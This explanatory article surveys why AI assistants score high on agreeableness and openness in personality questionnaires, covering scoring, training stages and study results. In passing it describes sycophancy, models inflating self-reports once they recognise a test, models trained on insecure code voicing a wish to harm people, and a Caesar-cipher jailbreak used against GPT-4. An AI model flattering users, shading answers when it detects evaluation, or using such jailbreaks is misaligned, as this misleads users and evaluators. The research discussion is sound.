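# Why AI assistants score high on agreeableness and openness

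## The two traits, how an assistant is made, and five explanations

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text a piece at a time, and their developers have trained them to hold conversations and carry out requests. When researchers give them the personality questionnaires that psychologists give to people, the assistants tend to score high on agreeableness and openness, meaning that they describe themselves as kinder, more cooperative, more curious and more imaginative than the average person does. Why they do so is an open question. *Persona vectors*, a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls the source of models' character traits "poorly understood" and the company's own efforts to shape them "more of an art than a science".

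"Personality" here means a pattern in a model's output and implies nothing about inner experience. A high agreeableness score means that the model rated statements such as "is considerate and kind to almost everyone" as true of itself. Caron and Srivastava (2022) ran one of the early tests of this sort in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*. They didn't assume that the models resembled people and asked only how a model's output might look in terms of human psychology. In *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, Cadei and Internò (2025) deny that a model has a "real personality" and treat its trait scores as products of training.

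### The Big Five and the two traits

The Big Five, the standard description of human personality, uses five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness (being organised and self-disciplined), extraversion (being outgoing and energetic), agreeableness, and neuroticism (being prone to anxiety and other negative emotions). Each trait covers several related characteristics. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, quote an older description of a Big Five trait as "a collection of many things that have something in common".

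Agreeableness is the trait of being kind, trusting, cooperative and accommodating. The guide to the *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, a questionnaire that researchers often use on language models, divides it into trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness. Both warmth toward users and a habit of giving way to them can raise an assistant's score. An assistant can be warm without being sycophantic, but a habit of giving way can become sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

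Openness is the trait of being curious, imaginative and receptive to new ideas and to art. It does not mean frankness, and Soto and John note that people outside psychology often mistake it for sociability, which is part of extraversion. Some of the statements used to measure openness fit a machine poorly. For example, "Is sophisticated in art, music, or literature" comes close to testing knowledge when the respondent has processed a large part of the world's published text.

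### From answers to a score

The BFI consists of 44 short phrases that complete the sentence "I see myself as someone who...". The respondent rates each one from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). "Is helpful and unselfish with others" counts toward agreeableness, and "is curious about many different things" counts toward openness.

Sixteen of the 44 phrases run the other way. Strong agreement with "tends to find fault with others" is a sign of low agreeableness, so the scorer reverses the answer by subtracting it from 6. A 5 becomes a 1, and a 4 becomes a 2. The trait score is then the average over all the statements for that trait. Agreeableness has five directly scored statements and four reversed ones:

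agreeableness = [sum of the 5 direct answers + sum of (6 − answer) over the 4 reversed items] ÷ 9

Suppose a model answers 5, 4, 4, 5 and 5 to the direct statements and 2, 1, 2 and 1 to the reversed ones. The reversed answers become 4, 5, 4 and 5, so the nine numbers add up to 41 and the score is 41 ÷ 9, or about 4.6. This is a self-report score, a trait score computed from the model's own ratings of statements about itself.

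Openness has eight direct statements and only two reversed ones, while agreeableness has five direct and four reversed. Soto and John trace the imbalance in openness to ordinary language, which has many more adjectives for high than for low levels of intellectual and creative interest. A respondent who answers 5 to every statement, regardless of its meaning, gets (8 × 5 + 2 × 1) ÷ 10 = 4.2 on openness and (5 × 5 + 4 × 1) ÷ 9 = 3.2 on agreeableness. Agreeing with every statement is therefore enough to make a respondent look very open, but it does much less to make them look agreeable.

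*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave the models the 44 items with the standard opening and the five-point scale, which works with a finished assistant. Caron and Srivastava had older models that could only complete text, so they rewrote statements from a similar questionnaire. They turned "I am the life of the party" into a sentence with a gap for "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always", and counted the most probable word as the answer. They concede that a word can be more probable simply because it is common in the training text, which can shift the absolute scores.

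### From base model to assistant

A language model consists of a fixed program and a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine what text it produces from a given input. Developers can influence the output either by training the model, which changes the weights, or by writing a prompt, which changes only the input text.

Olmo 3 7B, a model with about seven billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, is convenient to follow because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released its training data and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training.

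Training begins with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, scientific papers and other documents. The model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable next time. Training on a further 100 billion tokens, weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering, and 50 billion from a mix rich in long documents completes the base model, a language model trained only to continue text and not yet made into an assistant. This base model had still seen a good deal of assistant-like text, because Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked-out reasoning into the 100-billion-token mix to prepare it for later training.

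A base model can already act as a crude assistant if its input is formatted the right way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes writing the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", perhaps after some sample conversations in which the Assistant is helpful, and letting the model continue it. This makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the model's weights.

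Post-training, which is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, makes the change permanent. It starts with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers to requests. This changes the model's weights so that similar answers become more probable. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational version, the examples cover general chat, reasoning and the use of software tools.

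Preference training then changes the weights again, making an answer more likely when people or models judge it better than another. What counts as better varies. For Olmo 3 Think, the sister model built for long reasoning, the preferred answers came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from a tiny model of the same family. Answers were ranked by the size of the model that produced them, so no rater had to like their tone. A last round of reinforcement learning changes the weights once more, rewarding Olmo 3 Instruct for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

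The Olmo 3 recipe has no separate stage of character training, which is post-training aimed at chosen personality traits such as curiosity or warmth. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) adds this stage to a comparable model, the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers write about ten first-person statements describing a character, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease" for the humorous one. A stronger model follows these statements to answer a set of prompts in character, while Llama answers the same prompts without them. Preference training then adjusts Llama's weights to favor the in-character answers. Afterwards, Llama writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and training on those changes its weights further.

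At deployment, the developer or operator adds a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to instruct the model. A shop might write "You are a cheerful assistant who helps customers choose shoes." The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the same checkpoint can be cheerful in one product and curt in another with different prompts.

### Five explanations

The high scores could enter at almost any point along this route, or at the very end, when a researcher hands over the questionnaire.

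The questionnaire itself may produce the profile. Yes-saying would raise openness scores in particular. Social desirability bias, the tendency to choose answers that make the respondent look good, would raise scores on both traits, since almost nobody thinks it good to be cold or incurious. A model could then score high without being especially agreeable in any other setting. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that models' self-reports predict their behaviour poorly, so this explanation remains quite plausible.

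Another explanation is that the model inherits the profile from pretraining text. Marks and colleagues describe a view in which a base model has to imitate all kinds of speakers and characters to predict what they write, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In a variant from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the assistant is assembled from fragments of many speakers and takes on whatever values those fragments contain. Experiments support some such link. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models only on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could pass to the assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to particular traits form early in pretraining and still shift those traits in the finished assistant. It concludes that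 pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". This supports inheritance less than it seems to, because a model needs some internal representation of kindness to write cruel characters as well as kind ones. A high agreeableness score depends on how strongly the assistant expresses the trait, which on this account is what post-training adjusts.

On the by-product view, an assistant's personality is a side effect of training it to be helpful. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would have given each answer in the training data, and expecting the assistant to become more like that character. They apply this idea to models that were trained to write insecure code and went on to express a wish to harm people. By the same logic, training on many patient, thorough answers should produce a kind character, and perhaps a curious one. Cadei and Internò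 emphasize human feedback, which they think acts as social approval and rewards agreeable answers. They expect a weaker effect on openness, because ordinary exchanges with an assistant seldom call for curiosity. In their data from 31 models, openness did rise less clearly over time than agreeableness.

Developers may also train the character on purpose. In *Claude's Character* (2024), Anthropic says it first used character training with Claude 3, and it lists curiosity and open-mindedness among the aims, which is close to a description of openness. Deliberate training can't be the direct cause in every model, because Maiya and colleagues observe that open post-training still aimed only at helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A model built that way has no designed character of its own, though it may have acquired one if its training answers came from another company's assistant.

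Finally, the system prompt may produce the profile. If the text before the questionnaire describes a friendly, helpful assistant, the model may score high on agreeableness only because it is following that description. It is harder to see why such a prompt would raise openness, unless it also mentions creativity or curiosity.

These explanations can all be partly true because they concern different stages of one process. Pretraining may supply a kind and curious character, helpfulness training may select it, character training may strengthen it, a system prompt may make it more prominent, and the questionnaire may then exaggerate the result. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the short version of the post by Marks and colleagues, argues for the importance of pretraining but also confirms that the company trains Claude to respond warmly. Each explanation may also matter more for one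 trait than the other. Agreeableness could owe most to helpfulness training, while openness could owe more to yes-saying or to design.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the prediction of each explanation on its own, as if the other four contributed nothing.

| Explanation | Change the question format | Test the base model | Remove the system prompt | Change the training objective |
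|---|---|---|---|---|
| The questionnaire produces the profile | Scores move a lot, and may fall to average | High scores wherever the format invites them | No change | No change, unless training alters how the model fills in forms |
| The model inherits it from pretraining text | Scores hold | Already high, or high once the input sets up an assistant | No change | Little change |
| Training for helpfulness produces it as a by-product | Scores hold | Not high; the rise comes with instruction or preference training | No change | Scores move when the standard of helpfulness changes, though nobody names a trait |
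| Developers train the character on purpose | Scores hold | Not high; the rise comes with character training | No change | Scores follow the list of chosen traits |
| The system prompt produces it | Scores hold while the prompt stays | Not high without the prompt | Scores fall | Little change while the prompt stays |

The helpfulness-training and character-training explanations predict nearly the same results in the first three columns. To tell them apart, a researcher has to alter the training or compare checkpoints from before and after each stage. It is easier to compare only the models before and after all of post-training, as Han and colleagues did with six base models and their instruction-tuned counterparts. They collected 27 answers per item from each model (three system prompts, three randomness settings, three repetitions). A difference between the two groups is evidence against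 pure inheritance, but it combines the effects of every stage of post-training.

*Represented but misread* (2026) makes a finer comparison. Its models include Olmo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage, and Olmo 3 7B, whose base model was post-trained in three different ways. Two of these produced Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct. The third, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no example answers to imitate. Since all three share their pretraining, a difference in their scores would have to come from post-training.

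Even a clean test of a base model is now harder to interpret because, as Cadei and Internò point out, text written by assistants ends up in the training data for new models. A recent base model that scores high on agreeableness might have inherited the trait from people or from earlier chatbots. Older models avoid this problem. Caron and Srivastava tested two, GPT-2 and BERT, and found that they scored below the human median on both traits. But the models were small and the test format was makeshift, so the result is only mild evidence against inheritance.

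Removing the system prompt has a similar limitation. In Maiya and colleagues' method, the description of the character starts as a system prompt for the stronger model and is then trained into Llama's weights. If scores hold after an operator deletes the current prompt, that prompt isn't the cause, but an earlier one used in training may be.

Changing the training objective is the most direct of the four tests. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on dialogues written to display a high or low level of a single trait. This induced the traits more strongly than prompting did, as measured by two Big Five questionnaires, so training on suitable data is enough to set a score. The study does not show whether ordinary helpfulness training raised the scores of the assistants that people use. Testing that requires an experiment that varies the helpfulness training and leaves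 personality out of the instructions.

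## What questionnaires find in finished assistants

In most tests, finished assistants score above the human average on agreeableness and openness, but the size of the gap depends on the questionnaire, and some models show no gap.

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave the BFI to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, 20 times each, to get baseline scores for a later experiment with cooperation games. They presented the statements one after another and repeated a statement whenever the model replied with anything but a number.

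The table compares the averages over the 20 runs with human averages that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2003. The last column shows how far GPT-5's average is from the human mean in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread.

| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Human mean (SD) | GPT-5's gap in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) | +1.1 |
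| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) | +0.85 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) | +1.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) | −0.1 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) | −1.1 |

To get the gap, subtract the human mean from the model's score and divide by the human SD:

openness: (4.69 − 3.98) ÷ 0.66 ≈ 1.1

agreeableness: (4.27 − 3.66) ÷ 0.72 ≈ 0.85

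If human scores followed a bell curve, GPT-5's self-ratings would be higher than those of about 86% of people on openness and about 80% on agreeableness. These percentages are rough because the scale stops at 5, which is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the human mean for openness.

The two traits are also part of a wider pattern. GPT-5 differs most from the human mean in conscientiousness, where it scores higher, and its neuroticism is about as far below the mean as its openness is above it. Its answers therefore describe someone organised and calm as well as kind and curious, and an explanation needs to cover all four traits. Sakai and colleagues suspect that the training data favor socially desirable answers. Extraversion doesn't quite fit this explanation, since being outgoing and energetic is usually considered desirable too, yet GPT-4o and GPT-5 score at the human average.

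Agreeableness hardly changed from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and openness rose by only 0.11. Whatever raises these two scores therefore already affected GPT-3.5-turbo. Conscientiousness, by contrast, rose by more than half a point between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

### The same model in different tests

Two older studies also tested GPT-3.5-turbo, so we can see how much the result depends on the test. *Who is ChatGPT?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the same 44-item questionnaire, with ten runs per model and the statements shuffled. *Personality testing of large language models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2024) used the newer 60-item BFI-2 and told the models to pretend to be human. The gaps below are measured against each study's own human norms.

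| Study | Questionnaire | Openness | Gap in SDs | Agreeableness | Gap in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | BFI | 4.58 | +0.9 | 4.24 | +0.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | BFI | 4.2 | +0.4 | 4.4 | +1.1 |
| Bodroža and colleagues | BFI-2 | 3.96 | +0.1 | 3.67 | 0.0 |

The spread comes from the model's answers rather than the choice of norms, because the three human means are nearly identical (3.9 to 3.98 for openness, 3.6 to 3.68 for agreeableness). The studies used different prompts and different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is, and Bodroža and colleagues used a variant of the model that accepts longer inputs. It isn't possible to say which of these differences mattered most.

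GPT-4o's agreeableness is about the same on the BFI (4.27) and the BFI-2 (4.30), but its openness drops from 4.68 to 4.17. Most of the seven models that Bodroža and colleagues tested show a similar gap between the traits. Five (GPT-3, GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama 3 and Mixtral) scored 0.8 to 1.0 SD above people on agreeableness, but none scored more than 0.4 SD above people on openness, and Gemini scored 0.8 SD below. Openness may be lower on the BFI-2 because that questionnaire has equal numbers of direct and reversed statements, so a tendency to agree with statements inflates the score less than it does on the BFI.

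Bodroža and colleagues also gave the models the HEXACO-100, a questionnaire with its own agreeableness scale. Four models answered that scale consistently enough to compare with people, and they scored between 0.9 and 2.0 SDs above the human mean. Only GPT-3 answered the openness scale consistently enough, and it scored about 0.3 SD above the human mean. In these data, high agreeableness carries over across questionnaires much better than high openness does.

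But that isn't a general rule. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) scored Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on two questionnaires with scales from 0 to 100. Agreeableness was 75.0 on the first and 88.5 on the second, while openness differed less, at 82.5 and 87.5. The 13.5-point difference in agreeableness equals about half a point on a five-point scale, nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5 and the average person on that trait.

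### Where models differ

Huang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, which Meta trained with the same architecture, data and strategy. The smaller model scored 3.8 on agreeableness, barely above the human 3.6, and the larger one scored 4.7. Their openness scores were almost equal, at 4.2 and 4.1. The larger model may have learned more from its training in kindness, or it may have been better at handling reversed statements.

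GPT-4 scored 4.8 on agreeableness in that study but only 4.2 on openness, so its agreeableness stood out far more, whereas GPT-5's openness stood out more. Huang and colleagues also tried to bypass GPT-4's safety training with a jailbreak that put the questions in a cipher, shifting each letter three places. Agreeableness fell to 3.9 and openness to 3.8, both close to the human averages. Huang and colleagues think the ciphered answers are closer to the model's real character. But the cipher also makes the statements harder to read, and misreadings pull scores toward the middle of the scale. The spread of agreeableness scores across runs also grew from 0.4 to 0.7, which is consistent with misreading.

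In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave the BFI-2 to six small open models, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 9B. The models differed significantly on four of the five traits, most clearly on agreeableness. This comparison is between models, so it doesn't show whether any of them scored higher than people. The researchers link the differences to design features such as vocabulary size, but the models also differed in training data and post-training, and the study can't separate these effects.

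The exceptions that are hardest to explain come from newer models. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian to 22 models, including several versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi and two models from Russian companies. Almost all of them scored high on neuroticism on the Eysenck Personality Inventory, whereas Sakai and colleagues had found low neuroticism with the BFI. Most also had elevated scores for suspicion and indirect hostility, which is hard to reconcile with high agreeableness. Yet 18 of the 22 scored high on a scale meant to detect people who make themselves look too good.

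On a third questionnaire, the 16PF, warmth was among the lowest of the 16 traits, averaging 39 out of 100. This may reflect reserve rather than unkindness, because the 16PF treats warmth as part of extraversion, and the same models scored low on liveliness and high on self-sufficiency. A score of 39 could also be ordinary for a person, since the 0-to-100 scale shows where a model falls within a range of scores, not how it compares with people.

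Language may account for some of the disagreement. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) gave the BFI in English and German to models that classify text rather than hold conversations. All six English-language models scored high on agreeableness, while openness varied more. Two multilingual models scored lower on agreeableness in German than in English, and one of them also scored lower on openness. Since these models weren't assistants, their high agreeableness can't have come from training to be helpful in conversation. But Caron and Srivastava, using a different method, found low scores for BERT, a model of the same general type.

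There is looser evidence for current assistants from Anthropic and xAI. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) had models describe themselves and matched the results to character types, such as the hero or the angel, rather than Big Five traits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out as intellectual, emotionally grounded and collaborative. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both came out as capable helpers, Grok 4 in an extreme form. Most open models had weak profiles or almost none, though Qwen2.5 32B had a stronger one than Claude. So some models from companies other than OpenAI also describe themselves as cooperative, though not all models do.

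### Stability over repeated testing

Within a single study, a model's trait scores usually change little when it retakes the test. Over 20 runs, GPT-5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.17 on openness and 0.18 on agreeableness, about a quarter of the spread among people. Sakai and colleagues also varied the temperature of the two older models and the amount of reasoning GPT-5 did before answering, and the average scores hardly changed. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou raised the temperature from 0 to 2, which accounted for only 3% of the variation in agreeableness and almost none in openness. Fedorinina and colleagues likewise found the BFI-2 very stable, unlike the questionnaires on anxiety and depression.

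In a harder test, Bodroža and colleagues gave each model the same questionnaires twice, five days apart, and checked whether it gave the same answers to the individual statements. Their measure is 1 when the two sets of answers match perfectly and near 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Values below 0.5 count as poor.

| Model | Agreeableness | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
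| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemini | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Agreeableness was more stable than openness in every model except GPT-4o, where the two were nearly equal. With only 12 statements per trait, the estimates are imprecise. GPT-4's values on both traits and Gemini's value on openness are statistically compatible with no agreement.

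GPT-4's answers to individual openness statements were unrelated across the two days, but its overall openness scores were almost the same because the changes cancelled out. A steady average can therefore hide answers that are close to arbitrary, and studies that report only the mean and SD of the trait score would miss this.

### Limits of the comparison with people

Running GPT-5 20 times is more like giving one person the same questionnaire 20 times than like surveying 20 people. The repeated runs give a very precise average (the standard error for openness is 0.17 ÷ √20, or about 0.04), but only for one model under one prompt. Huang and colleagues compared ten runs of a model with a human group and tested for significance as though the runs were ten individuals, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

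*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* avoids this in its main analysis by weighting each model's 30 runs to count together as one respondent. The 25 models still amount to fewer than 25 independent cases, because models in the same developer's family, such as Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, share training data and methods.

The human norms also have problems. Bodroža and colleagues took theirs from an internet sample, which leaves out people who don't fill in questionnaires online. Huang and colleagues describe their comparison group as 1,221 people aged 16 to 28 in three Chinese provinces, but they cite the same paper as Sakai and colleagues, and its title refers to "early and middle adulthood", so it is unclear whom the numbers describe. The human averages agree closely across the three studies, so swapping one set for another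 would barely change the gaps between assistants and people. Comparing assistants with nurses or teachers, whose work also consists of helping people, might change the gaps much more.

A finished assistant's scores also mix together the effects of every possible cause, including any instructions that come before the questionnaire. Huang and colleagues began their system prompt by telling the model that it was "a helpful assistant". Bodroža and colleagues used Gemini through Google's app and Llama 3 through a site run by Perplexity, an AI search company. Either service could have added instructions that the researchers never saw.

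Consumer apps may also add the user's own history. Fedorinina and colleagues asked 15 people to fill in the questionnaires and then to have their regular chatbot do the same. Across 40 scales, each person's scores correlated with their chatbot's at between 0.44 and 0.88. Most people and most chatbots score higher on certain scales than on others, which would produce a correlation even if the chatbots had not taken on their users' personalities. Comparing each chatbot with the other 14 users would show whether it resembles its own user more than it resembles a stranger.

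## How much of the score the questionnaire creates

Social desirability bias, the habit of choosing answers that look good, can inflate questionnaire scores. Psychologists detect it in people with tests such as the Marlowe-Crowne scale, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes one of its statements: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Few people could truthfully agree, so someone who endorses many such statements is probably trying to make a good impression. Most of the models that Fedorinina and colleagues tested scored high on a similar scale. But these scales rely on the assumption that everyone shares certain common failings, and a language model may truthfully deny some of them because it has no daily life.

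Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. A respondent with this bias would agree with both "Get excited by new ideas" and "Am not interested in abstract ideas", although the first indicates high openness and the second low openness. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% in human surveys.

Answers can also depend on the wording of the instructions or the order of the options. For example, a questionnaire may present the statement "Love to help others" with five options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". A model that favors the first option in any list will look kind, but it will look selfish if the researcher reverses the list.

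Reversed statements help against agreement bias but not against social desirability bias, since a respondent who wants to look good rejects them. So a questionnaire with equal numbers of direct and reversed statements can still produce a flattering profile.

### More statements, more flattering answers

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) tested for social desirability bias by giving eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta a 100-statement Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes. Each batch opened a new session, so the model couldn't see statements from earlier batches. If the answers depended only on the statements, batch size would make no difference.

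GPT-4's scores moved toward the desirable end on all five traits. The table gives averages over 30 runs, with changes calculated before rounding.

| Trait | One statement per prompt | Twenty per prompt | Change | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +0.77 | 1.40 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +0.77 | 1.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +0.96 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.73 | 0.89 |
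| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −0.85 | 1.11 |

These changes are as large as the gap between AI assistants and people. In the data from Sakai and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.71 points above people on openness and 0.61 above them on agreeableness. GPT-4's score on each trait rose by 0.77 just from seeing 20 statements instead of one. The models and questionnaires differ, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

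The other models' scores shifted less. Going from one statement per prompt to ten moved GPT-4's scores by an average of 1.06 human SDs across the five traits, and Llama 3 70B's by 0.98. The average shift was 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5, 0.37 for the older text-davinci-002, 0.36 for PaLM 2, 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.18 for Llama 2 70B. Within each company's models, the newer or larger ones were more biased.

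Salecha and colleagues think that the models recognise a personality test and adjust their answers. When shown five randomly chosen statements and asked for the source, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test and gave it a single statement, its answers shifted about as much as they had with five statements per prompt. This is good evidence that recognition contributes to the shift, because the number of statements stayed at one. But recognition can't be the only factor, because Claude 3 also identified the survey more than 90% of the time, and both Opus and Haiku shifted much less than GPT-4.

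The shift stayed about the same size when Salecha and colleagues reworded the statements by hand, which suggests that memorised answers to a well-known questionnaire don't explain it. Shuffling the statements or raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 also made little difference.

The one-statement scores don't necessarily show GPT-4's real personality, and the amount by which other scores exceed them isn't necessarily all distortion. Four of the five are within about 0.3 points of 3, the middle of the scale, and a model that avoids committing itself would produce the same numbers. Agreeableness is the exception at 3.64, so GPT-4 described itself as somewhat agreeable even without a long questionnaire to recognise. Its openness was much closer to neutral.

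### Agreement with any statement

Part of the shift could come from GPT-4 agreeing more as the batches got larger. Agreement alone would raise its trait scores when every statement described the high end of a trait and lower them when every statement described the low end. Salecha and colleagues wrote both versions. With only direct statements, the average shift toward the desirable end was 0.76 points, close to the 0.81 on the standard questionnaire. With only reversed statements, which they made by adding negations, it was 0.38 points, or 0.54 human SDs. The shift halved but kept its direction, so agreement bias can't be the main cause.

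Agreement bias doesn't explain the missing half well. If it were the cause, the standard questionnaire, which mixes direct and reversed statements, should fall between the two other versions, but it matched the all-direct one. GPT-4 may handle negated sentences less well and give answers to them that are closer to the middle of the scale.

Direct tests of agreement bias in language models are recent and easy to get wrong. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* criticises the first, from 2024, for turning survey questions into yes-or-no questions by adding "don't you agree" or "wouldn't you agree". Such negative phrasing affects people's answers too, so a model that says yes may be responding to the added phrase. The 2024 test was also small, with 176 questions and 352 responses.

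An experiment on wording shows more striking signs of agreement bias. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models a questionnaire with 60 statements per trait. They used three prompts from earlier studies, which ask for the same judgement in different formats, and reversed the options or the scale in each. ChatGPT's averages were as follows.

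| Prompt | Openness | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.48 | 3.72 | 4.27 |
| Lettered options, reversed | 4.03 | 3.93 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.32 | 3.08 | 3.20 |
| Numbered options, reversed | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.75 |
| Plain 1-to-5 scale | 2.57 | 2.68 | 2.52 |
| Plain 1-to-5 scale, reversed | 3.60 | 3.22 | 3.55 |

Openness scores vary by 1.9 points and agreeableness scores by 1.25. Stranger still, neuroticism rises and falls with openness, staying within about 0.2 points of it, whereas assistants in most other studies score high on openness and low on neuroticism.

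ChatGPT may have answered "moderately accurate" to nearly every statement, and the averages may have used raw answers without reverse-scoring any. That would explain why, with the lettered options reversed, the standard deviation across the 60 openness statements was only 0.18, even though agreeing with some of them, such as "Dislike changes", indicates low openness. It would also explain the high neuroticism score. If so, the table mostly records how readily ChatGPT agreed with statements under each prompt and contains little information about openness or agreeableness.

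### Wording and order

Gupta and colleagues conclude more broadly that self-assessment tests are unreliable for language models. They compared pairs of prompts for each trait, 30 comparisons per model, and found significant differences in 29 for ChatGPT and between 19 and 26 for the Llama 2 models. But earlier research had found that reversing the options doesn't change the results in people.

The questionnaire's effect looks smaller in the 2023 study that put GPT-4's questionnaire into a cipher. The study also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the BFI under six differently worded instructions. Agreeableness ranged only from 4.10 to 4.41, well above the human average under every instruction. Openness ranged from 3.85, slightly below the human average, to 4.62, a full standard deviation above it. The 4.62 came from an instruction to reason step by step before answering, and the next-highest openness score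 was 4.34.

Six prompts is a small sample, and each prompt changes several things at once. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested each of four models on all 2,500 combinations of five instructions, five phrasings of the statements, ten languages, five ways of labelling the options and two option orders. The instructions included the templates that Gupta and colleagues had used.

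| Model | Openness, mean (SD across settings) | Agreeableness, mean (SD across settings) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.31 (0.44) | 4.13 (0.38) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.77 (0.87) | 4.30 (0.81) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 4.15 (0.53) | 4.22 (0.46) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.94 (0.75) | 4.07 (0.65) |

All four models have a higher average agreeableness score than people. But GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B score at or slightly below the human average on openness, so high openness depends more than high agreeableness does on which model and prompt a researcher uses.

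For GPT-3.5-turbo, no single choice about how to present the questionnaire changed the average scores much. Changing the instruction moved mean openness by at most 0.14 points and agreeableness by at most 0.04. Rephrasing the statements moved agreeableness more, by up to 0.17. Reversing the options changed openness by 0.09 and agreeableness by 0.13, and the order of the statements had no significant effect in a smaller test. The researchers conclude that the BFI is reliable enough for this model. That is fair for an average over many settings, but most studies use only one. GPT-4 Turbo's scores varied more across settings than people's scores vary from person to person, so a study with a single prompt could get a very different result depending on the prompt.

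This stability also isn't evidence against social desirability bias. The model was given 17 to 27 statements at once in every setting, and according to Salecha and colleagues, models given that many have usually recognised the test and shifted their answers. Rewording the instructions wouldn't remove such a shift.

### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried to remove the bias by changing the questionnaire's format. The model compares two statements and reports which describes it better, instead of rating one statement at a time. If both statements sound equally good, neither choice is more flattering.

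The researchers first measured how desirable each statement sounds. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate about 100 Big Five statements from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable), 30 times each. As a check, they had both models rate 100 English adjectives that people had already rated, and the correlation with the human ratings was 0.95.

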